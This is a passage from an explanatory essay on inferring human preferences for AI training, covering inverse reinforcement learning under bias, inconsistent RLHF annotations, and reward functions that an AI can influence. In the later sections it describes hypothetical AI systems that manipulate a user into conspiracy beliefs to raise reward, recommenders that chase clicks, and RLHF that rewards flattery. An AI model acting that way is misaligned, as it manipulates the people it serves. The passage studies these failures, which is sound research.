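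In one test, the person ate at a donut shop on two days and at the cafe on the third, when she took the long way round. A model that doesn't include temptation would infer that she preferred donuts and treat the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. Of 50 people asked, 54% also thought she preferred the cafe. That is weak support, since 50 coin tosses would often come out as unevenly. In another experiment, 120 people who knew that she had often gone to the cafe before rated explanations for what she did. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

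The program treats the value of each meal before discounting as what she really wants, so it counts any effect of being close to the donuts as a mistake. Someone who thought that people know best what they want when the food is in front of them could conclude from the same observations that she prefers donuts. Hausman and his critics disagreed in much the same way about Joe and the cake. Evans and colleagues could check their answer only against other people's opinions, and they made finding a better standard a priority for future work.

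If people construct their views about what counts as a mistake, asking them to identify their own mistakes raises the original problem again. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

### Learning the bias from data

No engineer could list every human bias, so it would help if a machine could learn the biases along with the reward function. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They illustrate the risk of choosing the wrong bias with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that attributed the student's late nights to hyperbolic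 discounting might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. It took a map and a reward function as input and predicted how someone would move. They simulated an optimal demonstrator, five with biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and a noisy version of each of these six. To score each method, they planned the best route for the inferred reward function and calculated what share of the available true reward that route would earn.

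Because of the impossibility result, the learning methods needed additional assumptions. All of them assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. One method also received the true reward functions for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks. Another received none, but started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, on the assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal.

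| Method | Reward earned, average of all 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
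| Learn both together, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |

On average, the learning methods did better than either fixed assumption, except when the near-optimal start was missing. Without it, the machine predicted the demonstrator's actions better than with any other method in the table, but the reward function it inferred was almost worthless. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it means an engineer can't judge from how well a machine predicts behaviour whether it has found the right reward function.

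Shah and colleagues describe their results as mixed. When they replaced the neural network with an exact planner, the reward function inferred from the optimal demonstrator yielded 98% of the available reward. They concluded that using an imprecise network hurt performance more than learning the biases helped.

Either assumption would be harder to apply to the person with the two bets. An engineer could tell the machine what this person wants in some easy cases, such as a 99% chance of $4 over a 1% chance of $4. But someone who thinks her prices are wrong and someone who thinks her choices are wrong would agree about those cases, so they don't help with the hard ones. Assuming that she is close to optimal doesn't help either, because her choices are optimal if her prices are wrong, and her prices are optimal if her choices are wrong. Which explanation makes her look closer to optimal will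 depend on whether the machine's data are mostly choices or mostly prices.

Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since they may have different biases in different areas of life. In preference reversals, people weigh the same two bets differently even within a single experiment.

### How wrong can the model be?

Any model of human error will be somewhat inaccurate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models are wrong in most applications. The important question is how much a wrong model distorts the inferred reward function.

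In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person was too short-sighted to see a large reward further away, so she went to a smaller one nearby. A machine that assumed she could see both would infer that she valued the smaller reward nearly as much as the larger one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers machines that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper bought the flashier of two packages because she had no way to evaluate the cheaper one, a machine that didn't realise this would infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the machine becomes confident that a person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

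Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any model of human behaviour and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but whose reward function the machine gets badly wrong. The proof gives this person a bias at exactly the actions the machine observes. In one example, some people are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose actions within a tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes, but the machine's only observation falls inside it. Hong and colleagues note that real people are unlikely to have biases that match a machine's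 data so precisely.

The encouraging theorem excludes such cases by requiring behaviour to change smoothly with the reward function. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to prefer vanilla. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. Then, on average over possible sets of observations,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

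Here D measures how much the person's behaviour differs from what the model predicts for someone with reward θ*, and c is a constant from the smoothness condition. Halving D halves the upper limit on the squared error, so a better model of the person brings the inferred reward closer to the true one.

Hong and colleagues tested this on data from ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. When the researchers modeled the players as near-perfect, the machine's estimate of the pad's position was therefore wrong. As they made the modeled player more like the real ones, the estimate steadily improved.

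Calculating D requires knowing θ*. The researchers knew where the landing pad was, but nobody has the equivalent information about the person with the two bets. If L is truly better for her, a model that treats her prices as the mistake has a large D even though it fits all her answers. The theorem is good news for engineers whose model of human error is roughly right, but it gives them no way to check whether theirs is. Hong and colleagues also assume that there is a unique true θ*. They measure the error in the reward parameters, not its consequences, and they point out that in some environments a small error in the reward function can lead to much worse results.

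### Work from 2026

Some recent research aims for reward functions that work in new situations, even if they aren't exactly right. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that this is possible when a machine has seen the person act in environments that differ enough from one another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to people who are slightly mistaken about their objective. Apart from the usual error from limited data, the learned reward function then transfers to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does.

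The guarantee holds only if a single reward function, close to the true one, explains what the person does in every environment. People who are merely noisier than the machine's model predicts can meet this condition, because more noise has the same effect as scaling down all the rewards. But if choosing and pricing count as two environments, no single reward function explains the behaviour of people who consistently reverse their preferences between them.

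*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still learning, whereas earlier models of bias assumed that a person's way of acting was fixed over time. This fits Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. But a machine that treated later answers as more accurate could be misled by the participants who listened to screams in Ariely and colleagues' experiment. Their orderly prices could make it look as if they had learned what they wanted, even though the prices still depended on an arbitrary first number.

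### Whether the reward is hidden or missing

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and prove that her behaviour alone can't show which one it is. The constructed-preference view is a claim about minds rather than evidence. It holds that on many questions a person has no ranking until someone asks. Neither claim implies the other, so the theorem doesn't show that preferences are constructed.

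The theorem applies even to a robot programmed to maximise a known reward function, because the robot's behaviour would also fit the reversed pair and endless others. Yet the robot has a true reward function, which anyone can read in its code. So a reward function can exist even when behaviour doesn't reveal it.

If neuroscientists could trace every step by which Nora reaches an answer, they might find one routine for choosing jobs, another for naming salaries, and no ranking that both routines use. Even with this complete account of how she answers, a machine could not recover her reward function, because she would not have one.

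The theorem undermines one argument for hidden preferences. Any behaviour, even that of someone with no preferences, fits some reward function, so finding one that fits is no evidence that the person had it in mind or that no other would fit. An engineer who assumes that choices between bets are never mistaken may get a single precise ranking for each person, whether or not that person had one before.

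How an engineer should treat the person with the two bets depends on whether she has a hidden ranking. If she does, the assumption that her prices are wrong is a guess about a fact, and the engineer should look for evidence about it, such as which answer she keeps after seeing that the two conflict. If she doesn't, the assumption is a decision about which of her answers should count, and the engineer should justify it to her. Two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students kept both conflicting answers even under pressure, so an engineer who wanted a single ranking from either of them would have to overrule one answer.

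## What human feedback on language models shows

Psychologists designed the two bets to produce a conflict. Annotators, who judge chatbots' answers for RLHF, have a more ordinary task. They read answers to everyday questions and say which is better, or how good each one is. Their judgements might be much steadier than the prices people put on bets. If so, engineers could fit one reward function to those judgements without worrying about how the questions were put to annotators.

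### Scoring answers and comparing them

The closest parallel in AI training to pricing bets and choosing between them is scoring answers and comparing them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two methods agree, using 500 pairs of answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. Thirteen online workers scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item, then checked whether the answer with the higher score was also the one that people picked.

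| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and comparisons agree | 40.6% |
| One is a tie and the other isn't | 45.0% |
| They favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the two modes disagree on about 60% of pairs, but most of those disagreements involve a tie. Only the disagreements in the last row resemble preference reversals. They make up about a third of the pairs with no tie in either mode (14.2 out of 41.5).

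Even these may have little to do with the response mode, because different people did the two tasks, and people often disagree even when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and the comparisons agree 63.1% of the time (40.6 plus half of 45.0). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since two groups of three should agree more often than one person agrees with a group. Still, they give little reason to think that changing the response mode added much to the usual disagreement between people. Lichtenstein and Slovic had a stronger design, because the same students did both tasks and the researchers could predict which way the reversals would go.

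Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for answers shown side by side. These disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of pairs, about as often as the comparisons did. So if the format matters, the cause may be seeing the answers together rather than using numbers. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students had explained his own inconsistency in much the same way. The annotators' explanations also suggest that they looked for different things when comparing than when scoring. In one case, those who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

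The response mode had a clearer effect on which training method seemed to work. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using judgements by GPT-3.5 because they had too few human judgements. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. Human annotators judged these picks against answers from an OpenAI model, and the researchers calculated how much more often the picks won than randomly chosen answers did.

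| How people judged the picks | Gain from training on comparisons | Gain from training on scores |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| By scoring | 4.3 points | 5.0 points |

An engineer who asked people for comparisons would conclude that training on comparisons worked twice as well, but one who asked for scores would see almost no difference.

Comparisons have a practical advantage over scores because people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, one annotator gave the highest or lowest of five scores 10% of the time and another 81%. The experts' rankings also agreed better with the group's when they compared items than when they scored them. But greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. If everyone relies on the most prominent attribute when choosing, as people seemed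 to do with the road safety programmes, they will agree more often whether or not that attribute deserves so much weight.

Engineers increasingly use language models as judges, and these models have a similar problem. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models both score individual answers and compare pairs of them. Even for the most consistent model, the two methods agreed on only 78% of pairs when the answers differed clearly in quality, and 42% when they were similar. The same model did both tasks, so disagreement between judges can't explain the mismatches, although tied scores might explain some of them.

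### Judging the same thing twice

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the answers engineers collect for RLHF often aren't preferences at all. They analysed two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. They used software to find near-identical prompts that the same person had judged, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

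Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. The PRISM pairs were matched by prompt, but people scored the replies, and only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies. Someone who gives a good reply 80 and a bad one 40 isn't inconsistent. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, with 55% of them inconsistent.

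The PluriHarms count comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers themselves thought one prompt was worse. For example, one asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. The remaining three pairs are more informative, because the researchers judged that the two prompts deserved the same score:

| Subject of the prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
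|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs of prompts, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. These differences look like failures of description invariance, as in the lung cancer study, but a single researcher decided that these prompts were equivalent, whereas survival and death rates are equivalent by arithmetic. Some annotators may have thought the second reactor prompt was less reckless because it mentions maximising power output.

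Ghafouri and colleagues then searched PRISM for cases in which one person had given different scores to the same reply from the same chatbot to the same prompt. They found 44 such pairs of scores, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them into four categories. The first, the *non-attitude*, comes from research on public opinion. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers.

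| Category | What the score reflects | Pairs | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | Whichever consideration comes to mind | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | Carelessness or confusion | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
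| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

Annotators' preferences about the neutral reply about Kanye West are plausibly constructed. An annotator will like the reply if they think about its balance but not if they think about its evasiveness. Query theory would predict that the score depends on which thought comes first.

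The numbers in the table are less persuasive than the examples. The researchers did the sorting themselves and concede that others might sort borderline cases differently. They classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by content, so that result largely follows from their definitions. They also acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce identical scores. Because they selected pairs with a gap of at least 15 points, the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often people give the same reply the same score.

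In their formal model, a person's hidden preference about an item can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means that the person has none. The assistance game leaves out this last possibility.

### Leaving out the inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Few prompts came in equivalent pairs, so the researchers needed another way to measure each person's inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated

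inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within a theme / variance expected for randomly chosen prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues drew groups of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt's harm score was above 50. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than the other half's. They conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient, which random noise would not do.

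However, this ratio measures how widely a person's scores are spread, not whether they contradict themselves. Suppose one annotator gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a plan for stalking a neighbour, and another gives 90 to both. The first annotator's scores vary more within the theme, even if she would give exactly the same scores next week. Strict annotators who score almost everything in a theme near the top of the scale will tend to look consistent, and this could produce much of the link between consistency and strictness.

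In an appendix, the researchers also report that verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the groups contained only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they contained only the less consistent half. Some verdicts evidently change whichever half is left out. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call it an open question whether doing so would produce a better one.

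### What one reward function makes of mixed answers

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns when the same comparison can get different answers. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they received, or what was on their mind.

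Engineers usually fit a score to each answer with the logistic choice formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, these scores rank the answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting:

Borda count of a = average probability that a beats another answer

Suppose a chatbot can give a detailed, friendly or rambling answer to a question about a sore knee. An annotator has accuracy in mind 60% of the time and then ranks the answers, from best to worst, as detailed, friendly, rambling. The other 40% of the time, she has warmth in mind and ranks them friendly, rambling, detailed.

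| Answer | Beats detailed | Beats friendly | Beats rambling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Friendly | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The reward model gives the friendly answer the highest score, although the annotator picks the detailed answer over it 60% of the time. Without the rambling answer, the detailed one would have won by 0.6 to 0.4. The rambling answer is worse than the friendly one in both states of mind, so it resembles job offer D, which made offer A more attractive just by being worse. But the rambling answer doesn't affect how this annotator compares the other two. The reward model creates the effect by combining her two rankings into one.

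Comparisons also leave out how much better one answer is than another. Here are two sets of utilities that the annotator might have:

| Case | State of mind | Detailed | Friendly | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy (60%) | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Warmth (40%) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Accuracy (60%) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | Warmth (40%) | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The detailed answer has the higher average utility in case 1, 7.2 to 3.2, and the friendly answer has the higher average in case 2, 9.4 to 6, but both cases produce identical comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

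Their own example concerns differences between people. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too well off to qualify for the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most feedback therefore favours answers that don't mention the grant, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but deprives low-income students of information they badly need.

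With a single annotator, the 60% depends partly on the question the engineers ask. If they asked her which answer was more accurate, she would think about accuracy more often, and if they asked which was more pleasant to read, she would think more about warmth. Either question could change which answer the reward model scores highest.

### Teaching people to fit the formula

Engineers can try to use this influence deliberately. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested ways of getting people to answer as a learning algorithm assumes they do. They used a simple driving game in which each move costs a point, each coin earns one, and reaching a red marker earns 50. People learned these rules, then watched pairs of short paths and said which path in each pair they preferred.

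An algorithm that learns from such answers needs a rule for how people judge an unfinished path. One rule uses the *partial return*, which is the total number of points earned so far. Another uses *regret*, which is the number of points lost by not making the best moves. Suppose the marker is ten moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 10 = 40. One driver takes three moves to collect two coins and ends 13 moves from the marker. The other drives three moves straight towards it.

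| Path | Partial return | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 + 50 − 13 = 36 | 4 |
| Heads for the marker | −3 | −3 + 50 − 7 = 40 | 0 |

Someone who judges paths by partial return will prefer the first, while someone who judges them by regret will prefer the second. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will interpret their answers incorrectly.

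The researchers tried showing people the relevant number beside each path, training them to calculate it, and changing the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Closer fit to partial return? | Closer fit to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
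| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| New question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not reliably |

In most cases the improved fit also helped the algorithm learn a reward function that led to good play. One exception was training people to use partial return, which produced poor results when they played the same game. Rewording also had an unintended effect in a version of the game with random tunnels. The researchers wrote a question to make people consider both the points earned and where the car ended up, but it reliably moved their answers towards regret and only slightly towards the intended rule.

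Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is reasonable in the game, because the researchers fixed the points in advance and could check the learned rewards against them. The question "Which path do you prefer?" also leaves unclear whether the rest of the journey counts, so asking a clearer question about a known score improves the measurement.

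Annotators have no table of points for scoring chatbots' answers. If engineers trained them to weight accuracy twice as heavily as warmth, their comparisons would become more consistent and a reward model would fit them better, whether or not any annotator had held that view before. The engineers would then be more like the decision analyst who has a resident revise her answers until they fit together. They could defend the training under something like Payne and colleagues' building code, but the better fit would not be evidence that they had found what the annotators wanted. To test whether the training changed annotators' preferences, engineers could train two similar groups on different rules and later ask them, without mentioning either rule, which of the resulting chatbots they would rather use. If both groups chose the same one, the training probably left their preferences intact.

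### Clear cases, averages and better noise models

A defender of RLHF can accept all this and reply that most judgements aren't so easily swayed. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the defender's claim.

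People with stable preferences could produce these figures if their choices vary somewhat at random. Someone who picks a favourite 85% of the time will make the same choice on two occasions with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 74%. For someone who picks it 70% of the time, the probability is 58%. Under the logistic rule, these two people have fixed utility differences between the options of about 1.7 and 0.8.

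However, training depends on comparisons that are hard to judge. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 questions. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, judgements conflicted for 14.5% of pairs. When all the answers came from a single capable model, 33.2% conflicted. Different students saw each pair in opposite orders, so these figures combine the effect of order with disagreement between people. Reinforcement learning resembles the second case, because it compares a model's answers with other answers from the same model. Engineers can drop pairs that are hard to judge from the data, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did before testing its models. But a reward model would still have to score similar answers during training, without any examples of how people judge them.

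In PluriHarms, errors sometimes cancelled out over many judgements, as the defender might hope. For the prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, yet the averages differed by only about 1 point. For the reactor prompts, the averages differed by 15 points. If the wording caused that gap, more annotators would have made the measurement more precise without removing the gap.

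Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks answers by their average utility. An annotator's distraction may well add variation of this kind, but a question that draws attention to accuracy doesn't, because it systematically helps some answers and hurts others.

Better noise models are the most promising of these defences. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a distribution of scores for each answer rather than a single score, and the distribution is wide when feedback conflicts. They tried it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The test prompts were *jailbreaks*, which trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the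 harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. When the new method ranked answers by the low end of their distributions, this fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%.

This worked because the designers knew that both standards mattered and had a good reason to be cautious when the two conflicted. A wide distribution of answers doesn't by itself show why they vary. Ghafouri and colleagues object that the possible causes call for different remedies. Engineers should discard or discount answers from people who have no opinion, but improve the question if its wording is influencing people, and they can't tell which to do from a single noise parameter.

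More data of the right kind could help. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators about 5% of the items twice, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repetition would identify careless annotators, but it can't distinguish a missing preference from a constructed one, so they also recommend rewording some items. Engineers would then need pairs of prompts that really ask for the same thing, and the dispute over the reactor prompts suggests that these are hard to write.

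## When the machine helps to form the preference

The questions engineers ask annotators can change the answers a chatbot later learns from. Once people are using the chatbot, its own questions, suggestions and advice can also change what they want, so it helps to form the preferences it is supposed to learn.

Doctors have faced this problem for longer. MacLean (2006), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, observes that consent distinguishes life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon. Slovic reports MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains the options has helped to produce that consent, and needs a way to do so without dominating the patient.

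In *Beyond Information* (2009), the physician Ronald Epstein and the psychologist Ellen Peters describe how easily a doctor can influence a patient. The doctor can quote survival rates instead of death rates, present a favoured treatment first, or make it look like the middle course. Epstein and Peters imagine two men with localised prostate cancer who must choose between surgery, radiotherapy and watchful waiting, with no compelling evidence for any of the three. One fears that surgery will spread the cancer, and the other wants all of it cut out. Both reject waiting because they feel that doing something is better than doing nothing. A doctor who questions this feeling may change their decision, but letting it pass leaves a possible misunderstanding in place. Epstein and Peters also criticise sending patients home to think it over alone, calling it "abandonment dressed as autonomy".

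### A reward function that changes

In the original assistance game, the parameter θ that describes what the human wants stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, allow it to change, and allow the machine to change it. Stuart Russell is one of the co-authors. Their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

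- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. Each one, θ, includes everything in the person's mind that affects how they evaluate the machine's actions, such as beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions the machine can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

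In an ordinary decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Here, each cognitive state has its own reward function and therefore its own best policy. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The rewards at each step are:

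| Bob's cognitive state | Machine does nothing | Machine shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each row also covers what Bob wants the machine to do if his state changes. In his natural state, he wants it never to show him such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to show him the material, even if he stops being one, so no policy can be best by both standards.

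### Adding up each moment's reward

One obvious approach is to score each action by what Bob thinks of it at the time and add up the scores. Suppose that he starts in his natural state and the machine acts H times. The totals are:

- Always do nothing: 10H
- Always show conspiracy theories: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing the theories scores 0. Over three steps, showing the theories leads by 100 to 30, and over ten it leads by 800 to 100, because Bob objects only once and approves from then on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, since each click comes from the user's state of mind at that moment.

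They also prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions and a permanent switch from one to the other. If the person's average reward can be higher after the switch than it could ever be before, a machine that maximises the sum of rewards over a long enough period will cause the switch.

Replacing −100 with a lower score wouldn't solve the problem. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give a first score low enough to outweigh all the later ones, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on like this forever. The sum also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. The scores don't guarantee that, just as they didn't for Nora and her colleague, who both scored a job at 0.75.

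Another suggestion is to treat Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. This simplifies the notation, but someone still has to decide which version of Bob should judge each action. If it is always Bob as he is at that moment, the machine has the same objective as before.

### Keeping the first reward function

Engineers could instead learn Bob's reward function once, at the start, and ignore his later views. If he starts in his natural state, doing nothing earns 10 per step and showing him conspiracy theories loses 100, so the machine leaves him alone.

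If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when his reward function is learned, the machine scores every conspiracy theory at 100 and keeps showing them to him. If he returns to his natural state, the machine will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because it still uses the old scores. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his reward function every few months might not help, because if the machine has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

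A machine that ignores Bob's later views may still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A machine that follows his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step then has a reward of −10 by his new standards.

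### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues' next example has the same rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the machine to convert Bob. The rewards and probabilities are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only these can recommend the nudge without also recommending the conversion. Designers have to add a judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate. People may disagree about Diana too, since she might reasonably want to rest without a machine bothering her.

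Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring a reward function from behaviour requires normative assumptions. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the machine is already given every reward function the person could have and how each action would change the person's reward function, so better inference won't remove the difficulty they describe.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

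| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can favour turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, and it can still push Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the machine | The machine can't help people improve on that development, and Derek still ends up as a poet |
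| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the machine must leave the development of their views unchanged | Rules out welcome influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The machine is less capable and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | One that designers have picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
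| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is even worse for Bob than real-time reward. After a single step, Bob would score being shown conspiracy theories at 100 if the system had shown them to him, but would score doing nothing at only 10 if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual form of RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. Training therefore rewards flattery or a confident tone if it has won them over by the time they finish reading.

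A machine that looked only one step ahead would not convert Bob if he started in his natural state, because the first step loses 100 points and the benefits come later. But clickbait pleases people immediately and disappoints them afterwards, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube's engineers explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, meaning that a policy must score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the machine must choose one that it can't improve under some of these reward functions without making it worse under others. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his natural self objects to everything else. Only inaction passes in Diana's case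 too, so the trainer would never nudge her.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers to make the problems visible. For real systems, we would first need to know whether an assistant can change its users' preferences at all.

### Evidence that assistants change people's answers

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whether talking to an AI about an emotional experience makes people more likely to want to do so again. In two experiments, participants recalled such an experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for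 next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

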